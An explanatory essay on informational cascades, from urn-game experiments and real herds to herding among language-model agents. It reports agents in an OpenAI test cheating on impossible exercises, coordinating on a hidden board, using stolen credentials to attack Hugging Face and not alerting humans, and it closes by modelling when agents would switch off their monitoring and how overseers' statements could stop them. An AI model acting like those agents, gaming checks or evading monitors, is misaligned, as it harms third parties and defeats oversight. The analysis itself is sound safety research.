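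In the next experiment, the computers played the rational strategy, which included copying. Each participant had a sheet listing what the computer would guess with either ball after every possible history. Participants could therefore look up which guesses would have been the same with both balls, and so carried no evidence, without reasoning about anyone's reasoning. Even so, excessive herding got worse. This counts against limited reasoning as the explanation and in favour of redundancy neglect. It also suggests that pointing out the copying may not weaken a herd, though a sheet of rules is a less direct reminder than a plain statement that eight of these ten people copied.

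When human players replaced the computers in the last experiment, participants were again reluctant to follow short runs. Those with weaker balls underrated the first few guesses because they doubted that the people making them had paid enough attention to their own balls. The same doubt reduced excessive herding among participants with strong balls. On this evidence, people hesitate to follow short runs because they distrust others' guesses, and they resist contrary evidence in long runs because they misweigh the evidence and fail to discount copies, though their distrust partly offsets these later errors.

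Redundancy neglect also depends on how visible the copying is. Eyster and colleagues gave 168 students a task that involved no probabilities. Each player saw a private whole number and every earlier estimate, then estimated the sum of all the numbers so far, including their own. When players moved one at a time, the right answer was the previous estimate plus their own number, and 75% of entries followed that rule. Most of the rest erred towards counting earlier numbers more than once. Players still earned 76% of the maximum, compared with 71% for ignoring everyone else.

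When four players moved at once, each second-round estimate included all four first-round numbers, so adding up the four estimates counted those numbers four times. To correct for this, a player in the third round should have subtracted the first-round total three times. But players gave any earlier entry a negative weight only about 35% of the time in that round, and less often later. Their estimates became far too extreme, and on average they would have earned more by reporting their own number alone. People who watch several others at once may therefore become much more overconfident than people who guess one at a time.

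*Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment that found no sign that redundancy neglect was the main problem. Players took turns stating what they thought a good was worth, after seeing earlier statements and a private signal. Early statements did not have the undue influence on later ones that redundancy neglect predicts. The results fitted overconfidence instead, because players acted as though they understood their own signal better than their predecessors had understood theirs.

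The difference may lie in what people can see. A stated belief, like an estimate of a running total, sums up everything before it, so a player can respond to the latest one and ignore the rest. A guess of red looks the same whether the guesser drew a red ball or copied the previous player, so ten such guesses look like ten independent opinions even when some were copied.

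## What happened when new information reached real herds?

In the laboratory, the experimenter knows what each player privately saw. Researchers studying farmers choosing seed, doctors choosing treatments or savers queuing outside a bank lack that information, so they have to infer a cascade from what the crowd did. Sudden reversals, which they often cite as evidence of a cascade, can also happen when the crowd's agreement was well founded.

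### When a reversal is evidence of fragility

The reversal of a real herd supports the 1992 theory only if it meets three conditions. People must have copied one another, rather than each reacting to the same public news or to their own experience. They must not have kept conforming because of penalties for dissent or gains from matching others. And the new information must have been small, no more informative than one person's private evidence.

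A fast reversal after strong evidence doesn't show that a crowd was fragile, because strong evidence can also reverse a well-informed crowd. Suppose that two crowds both favour red. One is in an urn-game cascade, with public odds of 5 to 2, and the other has pooled a great deal of evidence and holds odds of 100 to 1. New evidence for blue with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 reverses both, leaving the first at 400 to 1 on blue and the second at 10 to 1. If the ratio is only 2, the odds on red in the cascade fall to 5 to 4, so the next player's own ball matters again, while the better-informed crowd drops to 50 to 1 and keeps choosing red.

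Bikhchandani and colleagues chose the examples in their 1992 paper partly because the behaviour displayed fragility, so the examples can illustrate the theory but can't show how often herds are fragile. To measure that, someone would have to pick a set of herds without knowing how they ended and count how many broke after a weak contrary disclosure. A herd that carried on after such a disclosure is unlikely to become a well-known story.

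Copying is easier to document than fragility. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Zhang on patients waiting for a kidney transplant, who turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Their situation is close to the urn game, since they choose in a fixed order and have no obvious reason to match one another. Zhang's work shows how a run of refusals can build up, but not how a small piece of good news about the kidney would affect that run.

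### The examples from the 1992 paper

Four of the paper's examples involve a change in behaviour that new information might explain. None of them clearly meets all three conditions.

| Example | Did people copy one another? | Did anything else hold the behaviour in place? | Was the new information small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | partly | little at first; machinery and bought seed later | no |
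| Hybrid corn in New Mexico | possibly, in the second year | courtesy towards the official who promoted it | no |
| Tonsillectomy | probably | possibly fees and professional caution | unclear |
| Oat bran | unclear | little | probably |

Hybrid corn is seed from a controlled cross between inbred lines. Ryan and Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that it left the experimental stage in about 1927, and that practically every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later. The farmers they interviewed waited nine years on average between hearing of the seed and planting it, and the reason they gave most often for adopting it was that their neighbours had. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested that the wait was a cascade on the old seed, and that further information about the new seed ended the cascade.

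That reading assumes that the farmers were wrong to wait. The economist Zvi Griliches, whose 1957 study made hybrid corn the standard example of how a technology spreads, thought that the new seed was better from the start and that farmers needed time to realise it. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, re-examined the field trials from 1926 to 1940. Hybrids yielded at least 1% more than the older varieties in all but two of the 166 comparisons by district and year. But farmers could save seed from the old corn, whereas they had to buy hybrid seed every year, so a higher yield did not guarantee a higher profit. Sutch concluded that hybrids had no clear economic advantage even in 1936. If so, farmers who kept to the old seed may have worked out that hybrids were not worth the extra expense.

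The information that changed farmers' minds was also substantial. Sutch attributes the early adoption to a long campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still had money in it. One experimental hybrid then did conspicuously well during the droughts of 1934 and 1936. Hybrids passed 10% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1936 and reached 99.5% in 1943. A drought tests the seed in every field at once, so it provides far more evidence than one extra private signal. Sutch accepts that imitation played a part in the later spread. By then farmers also had other reasons not to go back, because they had invested in tractors and fertiliser tanks and no longer had their own seed to plant.

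The New Mexico case fits the theory better in one respect, because adoption of hybrid seed rose and then fell. Apodaca (1952), in *Human Problems in Technological Change*, described a village with 84 corn growers where a government adviser introduced the seed.

| Year | Growers planting hybrid corn | Share of the 84 growers |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 0 | 0% |
| 1946 | 40 | 48% |
| 1947 | 60 | 71% |
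| 1948 | 30 | 36% |
| 1949 | 3 | 4% |

The 1992 paper gives the peak as 60% and the low point as 3%. These figures appear to be Apodaca's head counts misread as percentages. The paper presents the episode as a possible wrong cascade that later gave way to a correct one.

The first growers could judge the seed by more than each other's choices. The adviser had planted a demonstration plot that yielded three times the usual crop, and the village leaders had explained the plan at a public meeting. The 40 who planted the seed in 1946 doubled their output, but their families disliked the corn from the first harvest. The tortillas fell apart, had the wrong colour and tasted odd. Even so, the number of growers planting it rose by 20 the next year. People could see what their neighbours planted and how much they harvested, but may not have heard the complaints over dinner. If so, they were like a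 player who hears the guesses but never sees the balls. Apodaca adds that the villagers were too courteous to contradict an expert, so some growers kept their doubts to themselves.

The collapse looks less like a broken cascade, because no small public signal set it off. Each family had eaten the corn for up to three years, so it had very strong private evidence about the tortillas. The growers who persisted after the first year hadn't set their own experience aside. They persisted because they hoped to get used to the taste and because the corn fed their animals well. Some of those who gave up in 1949 may have copied the 30 who had given up the year before, but we can't tell from the yearly totals.

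Tonsillectomy has the strongest signs of copying. According to the 1992 paper, the tonsillectomy rate in 1938 was half the national rate in some parts of England and three times the national rate in others, and by around 1970 the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. No one could find any explanation except differences in medical opinion. No controlled study supported the operation, and rates would be expected to vary this much if doctors in each area had followed a few early colleagues. But surgeons also earned fees from the operation, and doctors ran less risk of blame if they did what other doctors did.

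The decline of tonsillectomy gives little support to the idea that cascades are fragile. A committee of Britain's Medical Research Council dismissed the operation as a ritual done for no particular reason, which should have been more than enough to break a fragile cascade. The 1992 paper doesn't link the later fall in tonsillectomies to this criticism or to any other single disclosure. Antibiotics also made throat infections easier to treat in the meantime, so the right choice may have changed along with the evidence.

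The new information about oat bran was probably small. The best-known study that turned people against it, published in 1990, tested 20 people. But the fad is hard to count as a cascade, because it began when people learned directly from medical reports that oat bran lowered cholesterol. A shopper who bought it after reading the news and stopped after reading more news was responding to two public signals of similar strength. Some shoppers no doubt copied others, but copying isn't needed to explain the fad's rise and fall.

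### Two large drug trials

Researchers can measure a reversal more closely with prescription records. For two decades, growing numbers of American women took hormones after the menopause. Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004), in *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy*, attribute the growth to a prevailing belief that the treatment had health benefits. The Women's Health Initiative, a large publicly funded research programme, tested that belief by giving 16,608 women either a pill that combined oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. In July 2002, the organisers stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The women on the pill had more heart disease, strokes, blood clots and breast cancer.

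Doctors prescribed less hormone therapy within months of a trial report of harm. Majumdar, Almasi and Stafford (2004), in *Promotion and prescribing of hormone therapy after report of harm by the Women's Health Initiative*, found that prescribing had been stable until the report. Pharmacies filled 22.4 million prescriptions for hormone therapy in the last full quarter before it, and 32% fewer in the first quarter of 2003. The fall was steepest for Prempro, a brand of the combined pill. Hersh and colleagues found that between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003, prescriptions fell 66% for Prempro and 33% for Premarin, which contains oestrogen alone.

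The reversal was fast and large, but the evidence behind it was far stronger than anything a single doctor could have had. In the trial, about 37 in every 10,000 women taking the hormones developed coronary heart disease each year, compared with 30 on the placebo. A doctor who had 100 patients on the hormones for ten years would expect 3.7 cases instead of 3.0, a difference nobody could notice without a comparison group. Doctors also had more to rely on than their colleagues' habits, because earlier observational studies had supported prescribing hormones. A profession that had weighed all the available evidence carefully could have reversed just as quickly.

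Manufacturers also cut their spending on promoting hormone therapy over the same nine months. Majumdar and colleagues found that it fell by 37%, from $71 million in the quarter before the report. The cuts were deepest for the standard dose of Prempro, at 61%. Some of the fall in prescriptions may therefore have come from less advertising and fewer sales visits. Many women took hormones to relieve hot flushes, and the trial gave no reason to doubt that they worked for this, so the prescribing that continued does not show that doctors were resisting the evidence.

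Doctors also became more cautious about prescribing oestrogen alone, although the 2002 report did not cover that treatment and its trial was still running. *Changes in U.S. prescribing patterns* found that visits at which doctors prescribed the combined treatment fell by 44%, and visits for oestrogen alone by 35%.

*Changes in U.S. prescribing patterns of menopausal hormone therapy, 2001-2003* reported no significant difference between the two declines after adjusting for differences between the patients. Doctors seem to have applied the bad news about one pill to related pills as well.

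Large trials don't always have this effect. In 2000 the organisers of ALLHAT, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, stopped its test of doxazosin early, after comparing the drug with an older diuretic in more than 24,000 patients and finding doxazosin riskier and no more effective. According to EmpowHER, a women's health website, researchers then saw only modest declines in doxazosin's use. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that a practice can persist despite evidence from more patients than the hormone trial had.

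Copying is only one possible reason doctors kept prescribing doxazosin. The drug does lower blood pressure, so it seemed to be working, and the harm appeared only when researchers counted cases of heart failure across thousands of patients. The doctors' own observations all misled them in the same direction, so each could have kept prescribing it without looking at what colleagues did. In the urn game, by contrast, a player's own draw points to the correct urn more often than not, and players go wrong by ignoring it. Some patients also took doxazosin for an enlarged prostate, which the trial did not test. Finally, the hormone trial was front-page news, but many doctors may not have heard about the doxazosin result, in which case it was not yet a public signal in the theory's sense.

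### A run on a bank

Savers who see others withdraw their money may conclude that the others know something. The 1992 paper lists bank runs among its possible cascades for this reason, but notes that each saver's withdrawal also directly affects how much the others can get back. A bank lends out most of what it takes in, so if enough people withdraw at once, even a sound bank can run out of cash, and the last in line may lose money.

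The run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. In September 2007, news broke that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. On Friday 14 September, the authorities announced the support and said that the regulator judged the bank solvent. Savers queued outside its branches that day, on Saturday and on Monday. On Monday evening the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, announced that the government would guarantee the bank's existing deposits, and the queues soon disappeared.

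The guarantee worked where the statement had not, but it did more than inform people. Deposit insurance at the time covered all of the first £2,000 and 90% of the next £33,000, so a saver with £30,000 stood to lose £2,800 if the bank failed. If that saver valued the time and trouble of queuing at £50, queuing was worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeded 50/2,800, or 1.8%. A reassuring statement that lowered the saver's estimate from 20% to 5% would still have left queuing worthwhile. A guarantee reduces the loss to zero, so even a saver who is certain that the bank will fail has little reason to queue.

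It also changes what savers expect of each other. Someone who believes the bank is sound but fears a run can stay at home once everyone else has a reason to do the same. The end of the run is therefore poor evidence that a small public signal can break an informational cascade. Friday's statement failed to stop the run, but that doesn't show much about whether small signals work, because the reassurance came in the same announcement as the news that the bank needed rescuing.

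### Corrections on social media

Online platforms provide far more data than any bank run, and they let researchers time a correction to the minute. On X, formerly Twitter, users of the Community Notes system propose short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's proposals. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

Studies of these notes often use "cascade" to mean a repost cascade, the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. Such a tree can grow without an informational cascade. People may repost something because they find it funny or agree with it, and may not look at how many others have reposted it.

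A correction can also shrink a repost tree by more than half without breaking an informational cascade. Suppose each repost leads to 0.8 further reposts on average. A single repost then starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 reposts, including the first. If a correction makes everyone 30% less likely to repost, the 0.8 becomes 0.56 and the average falls to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. The correction removes about 55% of the reposts, but there was no informational cascade to break, because nobody in the example learned anything from anyone else's choice.

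In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which users had proposed notes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a comparison from posts whose notes never appeared, weighted so that their combined history of views, likes, replies and reposts matched that of the noted post until its note appeared. As a check, they treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect in that hour.

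| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The two columns differ because of the delay before a note appears. The repost figures imply that about three quarters of reposts had already happened when the note appeared. The average post in the study collected 1,975 reposts with a note and would have collected 2,234 without one. Notes that appeared soon after the post had the largest effect. Noted posts also spread through shorter chains of people than un-noted posts that grew by the same amount, but their repost trees were just as broad at the widest level.

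Other estimates vary. Slaughter and colleagues describe an experiment by X in which notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one team first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, then found no effect on engagement with misinformation in a later analysis. The results depend partly on what researchers assume would have happened without a note, since X does not choose at random which posts receive one. The comparison by Slaughter and colleagues handles this better than a simple before-and-after difference, but it could still overstate the effect of notes if the posts that receive them were about to fade anyway.

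Slaughter and colleagues estimate that more than half of the expected reposting continues after a note appears. Many of the people who repost may have seen the note and shared the post for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, so the estimate doesn't show that informational cascades are sturdy.

Notes seem to have weaker effects on the people involved than on the posts. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) examined what happens to a user's following after a note, and reached the conclusion in its title. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used posts from October 2022 to June 2024 to compare users whose posts received a visible note with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that never appeared. It detected no reduction in the corrected users' later misleading posts relative to the other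 group. A user who keeps posting misleading material to the same audience can start another chain of reposts, and most of it may again have spread before a note appears.

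## How do groups of AI agents respond to a correction?

A language-model agent is an AI program that generates text and can also take actions such as searching the web, running code or messaging other agents. Groups of these agents often accept false claims that each agent would reject alone. A correction can undo much of the damage if it reaches every agent and addresses the specific claim. But the experiments don't yet show whether cascades among AI agents are fragile in the sense of the 1992 theory. A large study of herding among language models included no correction, and a study of corrections did not distinguish copying from persuasion by a single false source.

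### Herding without a correction

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, proved a version of the 1992 result for language-model agents. Under the paper's assumptions, agents that act in turn and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule enter a cascade after a finite number of turns. The theorem describes how a cascade forms but doesn't cover what ends one. Because the protocol supplies Bayes' rule, the theorem also can't show whether models that weighed other agents' choices in their own way would make the errors people make in the laboratory.

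Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, did leave the weighing to the models. They adapted the Music Lab, an earlier online experiment in which people chose songs to download. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. Some groups saw no information about other agents. Others saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the songs listed either in random order or with the most recommended first. The experiment used 13 models and 168,480 agents. Every group consisted of copies of one model.

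Seeing the counts changed what all 13 models recommended. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each group's recommendations diverged from those of agents that saw no counts, and did the same for downloads in the human experiment. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure with random lists and four times with ordered lists. Chance differences in early choices also persisted. For every model, with ordered lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did.

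People's later choices corrected such accidents more reliably than the models' did. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the models, the change varied in direction and averaged close to zero with ordered lists. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5's divergence with ordered lists was close to that of the human groups, but herding less did not ensure self-correction. Most of the 13 models are no longer current, so these figures may overstate herding among the newest models.

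The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to the songs instead of reading lyrics and could sample as many as they wanted. There is also no right choice of song, so the experiment, unlike the urn game, can't show how often agents followed others against a private signal.

It does show a way herds can form that the urn game lacks. Every urn player gets a ball, but these agents had to choose which evidence to look at, and the counts influenced that choice. An agent that opens the four most popular songs learns nothing about the other 44, and a song that nobody opens can't gain recommendations. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open 12 songs instead of four, the groups diverged less from independent judgment, so some of the herding came from agents never seeing evidence that might have changed their choice.

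### Corrections after a false claim has spread

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a false claim spread through groups of six AI agents and then tried to correct it. One agent in each group, the fabricator, promoted an invented claim that a named thing belonged to a particular category. The other five had no instruction to favour the claim. In each of ten rounds, they read messages from other agents, searched a small simulated web, updated their private notes and stated whether they accepted the claim, rejected it or were uncertain. An agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in later searches.

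When Yu and colleagues asked each of ten models about the false claims on its own, no model accepted more than about 9% of them. In groups, acceptance at the end ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. Acceptance averaged 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, 50.4% for GPT-5.5, 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 across three communication networks. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, since Qwen3-32B accepted more false claims than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

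In runs with two small models, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator halfway through but left its articles and the other agents' notes in place. Acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility they tested.

They also compared four defences. Two ran from the start, and two began in round 6, after the fabricator had gone.

| Defence | Start | Agents accepting the false claim | Claims that all five agents accepted |
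|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | first round | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official" label on the original web pages | first round | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Refutations published on the simulated web | round 6 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | round 6 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The message sent to every agent removed about two thirds of the acceptance, and the published refutations removed about one third. Part of the gap may be because agents were less likely to see the refutations. An agent saw only the top three search results, and a group that had accepted the claim from the first round would have put about 30 supporting articles on the web by round 6. A refutation had to outrank those articles to be seen.

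All of those articles would trace back to one fabricator, so an agent that counted them as independent evidence would be showing redundancy neglect. But acceptance didn't depend on the copies. In a separate test without corrections, it stayed high even when the five agents never published anything.

The last two columns also show how the groups changed their minds. With published refutations, all five agents accepted the false claim in 53.0% of cases. The other 47.0% of cases contributed only 4.1 points to the 57.1% average, so about 9% of agents accepted the claim in those cases (4.1 ÷ 47.0). Groups therefore tended either to keep the false claim unanimously or to drop it almost completely. After the message to every agent, unanimous acceptance was much rarer, but about 19% of agents still accepted the claim when acceptance was not unanimous.

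The acceptance figures don't distinguish agents that rejected the claim from agents that were uncertain about it, so a fall in acceptance doesn't mean that the agents came to believe the claim was false. In the terms of the urn game, the correction clearly broke many of the agreements, but the figures don't show how many it reversed.

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to pool separate pieces of first-hand evidence to recover a fact. One agent with a key piece lied about it, and honest agents went on relaying the lie after the liar had left. Adding observers weakened the consensus on the wrong answer, but the observers had no first-hand evidence to put in its place, and the group became uncertain instead of agreeing on the right answer.

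In their experiment, Yu and colleagues put the "official" label on background pages written before the fabricator arrived. None of those pages mentioned the invented thing, so they neither supported nor contradicted the claim. This makes the label's failure less surprising. An official label on the refutation itself might have helped.

The table also does not show that late corrections work better than early ones, because the corrections differed in content as well as timing. The two early defences were general, while the two late ones addressed the specific claim. Separating the two effects would require testing the same correction at different rounds.

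These groups may not have been in informational cascades. In the network used for the defences, every agent heard from the fabricator directly and could find its articles, so all five agents could have accepted the claim without influencing one another. If they did, the correction replaced one outside message with another, much as later medical news replaced earlier news about oat bran. Every claim tested was also false, so an agent that rejected whatever a correction told it to reject would have scored perfectly. A false correction would have made that agent reject a true claim just as easily.

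The results for corrections probably come from a single small model, Qwen3-8B, because the 84.4% figure without a defence matches that model's result. Newer models have long since superseded it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 accepted far fewer false claims, but we can't tell from this how readily they would give up the ones they did accept.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to reconstruct what followed in *Brief independent investigation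 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that both ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI never intended to release the research model and has since deactivated it. The incident is therefore evidence about recent, highly capable agents, but not about agents as the public normally uses them.

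At first about 20% of the agents on the board took part in the attack. After one agent confirmed on July 11 that it could extract data from Hugging Face, the share rose to over 90% within hours. An informational cascade could produce such a rise if agents took the growing number of participants as a sign that the attack was worthwhile. But the agents also had the same news, and copies of the same model with similar tasks might respond to it in the same way without imitating one another.

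The agents' written reasoning does not settle which it was. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and most of those 100 gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the automated scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
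| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These categories don't show whether an agent joined because others had. At least one agent gave the behaviour of others as a reason. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That fits a defection cascade, in which each AI system takes the defection of others as evidence that it should defect too. But the agent also gave the impossible task as a reason, and one remark can't show how much the others' example mattered.

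Several other explanations fit. Agents shared what they found, so each could gain more from the attack if many others took part. Some followed assignments, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The classification is also uncertain, because METR did not have time to check it carefully and the AI agents that helped with the analysis were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

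Most of the agents knew without a correction that the attack was off limits. Their original instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each exercise and warned that other approaches would fail. METR found that agents often acknowledged that their approach was not the intended one, and some questioned whether it was ethical. If an agent already knows that an action breaks the rules, repeating the rule gives it little new evidence. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, the correction gave agents information they lacked.

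The agents did share one important false belief, that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and the attack grew out of that effort. The belief came from their reading of a published paper about the exercises, so they could all have made the same mistake without copying one another. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, which made it hard for the others to learn how the scoring worked. Nobody gave the agents the correct information, so we don't know how they would have responded to a correction.

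### Objections and warnings

METR found that ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. One agent called the activity malicious in its reasoning and decided not to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems but kept using stolen credentials. The report does not describe either agent persuading others to stop.

One objection did work. An agent proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan. The vetoing agent appears to have been the one that found the Hugging Face credentials, so it was limiting the attack's methods without opposing the attack. The objection was also easier to heed than one against an attack already under way, because the first agent had asked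 before acting.

Warnings about practical dangers also had an effect. When one agent tried a risky experiment on its own environment and never returned, others warned the board not to repeat it. METR found that agents then became much more cautious about such experiments. A theory about why their environments kept restarting also lost support once agents reported counterexamples. These agents could therefore change course after a little public evidence about whether something would work. Posts on the same board did much less to restrain behaviour that the agents already recognised as wrong.

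No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, some thought they had no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### How the attack ended

The attack ended because the agents stopped running or lost access, not because they changed their minds. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down but could not establish the cause. On July 13, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, and one reported this on the board. After losing access to Hugging Face, agents still on the board that day went back to attacking OpenAI's own internal software.

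OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company had missed earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert linked it to agents using internal software as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and began containing it on July 20.

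Between those two alerts, OpenAI unintentionally tested how a group of agents behaves after losing the record of others' actions. After a fault on July 4, it took the compromised software offline and replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. It also closed some of the security gaps. In the urn game, erasing every guess would end a cascade and return the players to even odds. The new tests began on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day.

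That quick return suggests the behaviour did not depend on the erased messages. According to OpenAI, the research agents that built the new board had trained while an earlier board was available, so training may have preserved the habit. The new agents also faced impossible exercises and shared software, as the old ones had. Either could lead agents back to the same behaviour without a record of earlier agents to copy.

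## Could overseers halt a defection cascade with corrective information?

Corrective information could halt a spread of defection among AI systems if each system defects mainly because it infers from the others that defection is right or will succeed. Such a spread rests on little evidence, so a modest fact could make the systems rely on their own evidence again. But the systems would have to believe the fact, and overseers (the people and institutions that supervise AI systems) have a reason to say "stop" whether or not defection is a mistake.

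### How automated systems might fail together

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described how many AI systems might escape human control in quick succession. He thought it very plausible that training would produce some systems that seek influence, and that these would behave well as long as doing so gained them influence. Eventually people might depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail at once. Influence-seeking systems would then care more about the influence they could hold after a catastrophe than about cooperating with existing institutions.

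Christiano expected the catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong in response to a local shock and make it worse. More systems then fail because they face conditions unlike those in their training, and frightened people add to the failures.

In Christiano's account, defection spreads because incentives change and because each failure disrupts the conditions in which other systems work. No system has to learn anything from another's defection. If one power station's failure overloads the next, telling the second station's controller that the first made a mistake does not reduce the overload. A defection cascade requires systems to learn from each other's defections, a step that Christiano did not describe.

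Readers of the essay argued about whether systems would need to coordinate to defect. One pointed out that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose, so they might police one another. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same time, which is possible but unlikely without strong coordination. Another replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period without coordinating, and that most leaders today refrain from coups because they see nothing to gain. The commanders may have inferred from one another's success that the central government could no longer punish them. But each seizure of power also weakened the government, which made the next one easier regardless of what anyone inferred.

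### The urn game with AI systems

The cascade model fits the AI case if its parts correspond as follows.

| Urn game | Defection cascade |
|---|---|
| Which urn the experimenter chose | Whether defection is right or will succeed |
| A player's own ball | A system's own evidence |
| A guess that later players hear | A choice to cooperate or defect that other systems can see |
| A ball drawn in public | A statement from the overseers |

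The "right" choice here is the one that best serves a system's own goals, which may not be what the overseers want.

Suppose a company runs a hundred AI agents, each of which could switch off the software that monitors it. An agent wants to do this only if the overseers wouldn't notice. Each has some evidence about that, correct two times in three, and can see what the others have done. As in the urn game, once the first two switch off their monitoring, the other 98 do the same regardless of their own evidence, and the public odds that the overseers won't notice stay at 5 to 2. An agent with contrary evidence is only 56% sure that they won't, so one public fact about the monitoring, slightly more accurate than the agent's own evidence, would be enough to change its mind.

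That conclusion depends on agents not seeing what happens to defectors. Suppose that monitoring, if it works, has a 10% chance of catching each defector within an hour, and that everyone would know about a capture. If twenty agents defect and an hour passes without a capture, the odds that defection is safe rise from 2.5 to 1 to about 21 to 1. A long run of unpunished defections can therefore be strong evidence that defection is safe, but a single visible capture would prove that the monitoring works.

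### How believable the overseers must be

Suppose the overseers always say "stop" when defection is a mistake, and say it with probability *f* when it is not. Hearing "stop" multiplies the odds that defection is right by *f*. An agent with contrary evidence starts from odds of 5 to 4 in favour of defecting, so the statement changes its choice if *f* is below 0.8, and the cascade breaks. An agent whose own evidence favours defection starts from odds of 5 to 1. It refrains only if *f* is below 0.2, and then the cascade reverses at once. If *f* is 1, the overseers always say "stop", so the statement carries no information.

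| Chance that overseers say "stop" when defection is right (*f*) | Public odds that defection is right after "stop" | What the next agent does | Chance that a mistaken defection cascade ends in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | defects | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 to 1 | defects | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 to 1 | follows its own evidence | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 to 1 | follows its own evidence | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 to 1 | cooperates | 100% |

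The agents don't need to trust the overseers much for the statement to break the cascade. Suppose the agents think the overseers are either honest, and say "stop" only when defection is a mistake, or manipulative, and always say it. Then *f* is the probability that the overseers are manipulative. The statement breaks the cascade if the agents put the probability of honesty above 20%, and reverses it at once if they put it above 80%.

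Repeating the statement adds nothing, because manipulative overseers would repeat it too. A second source can help if its errors are independent of the first source's. One source with an *f* of 0.85 is too weak to break the cascade alone, but two together multiply the odds by 0.72, which is enough.

Overseers can keep *f* low only by staying silent in most cases where defection really would serve the agents. The drawback is that an agent that knows this rule will take silence as proof that it should defect.

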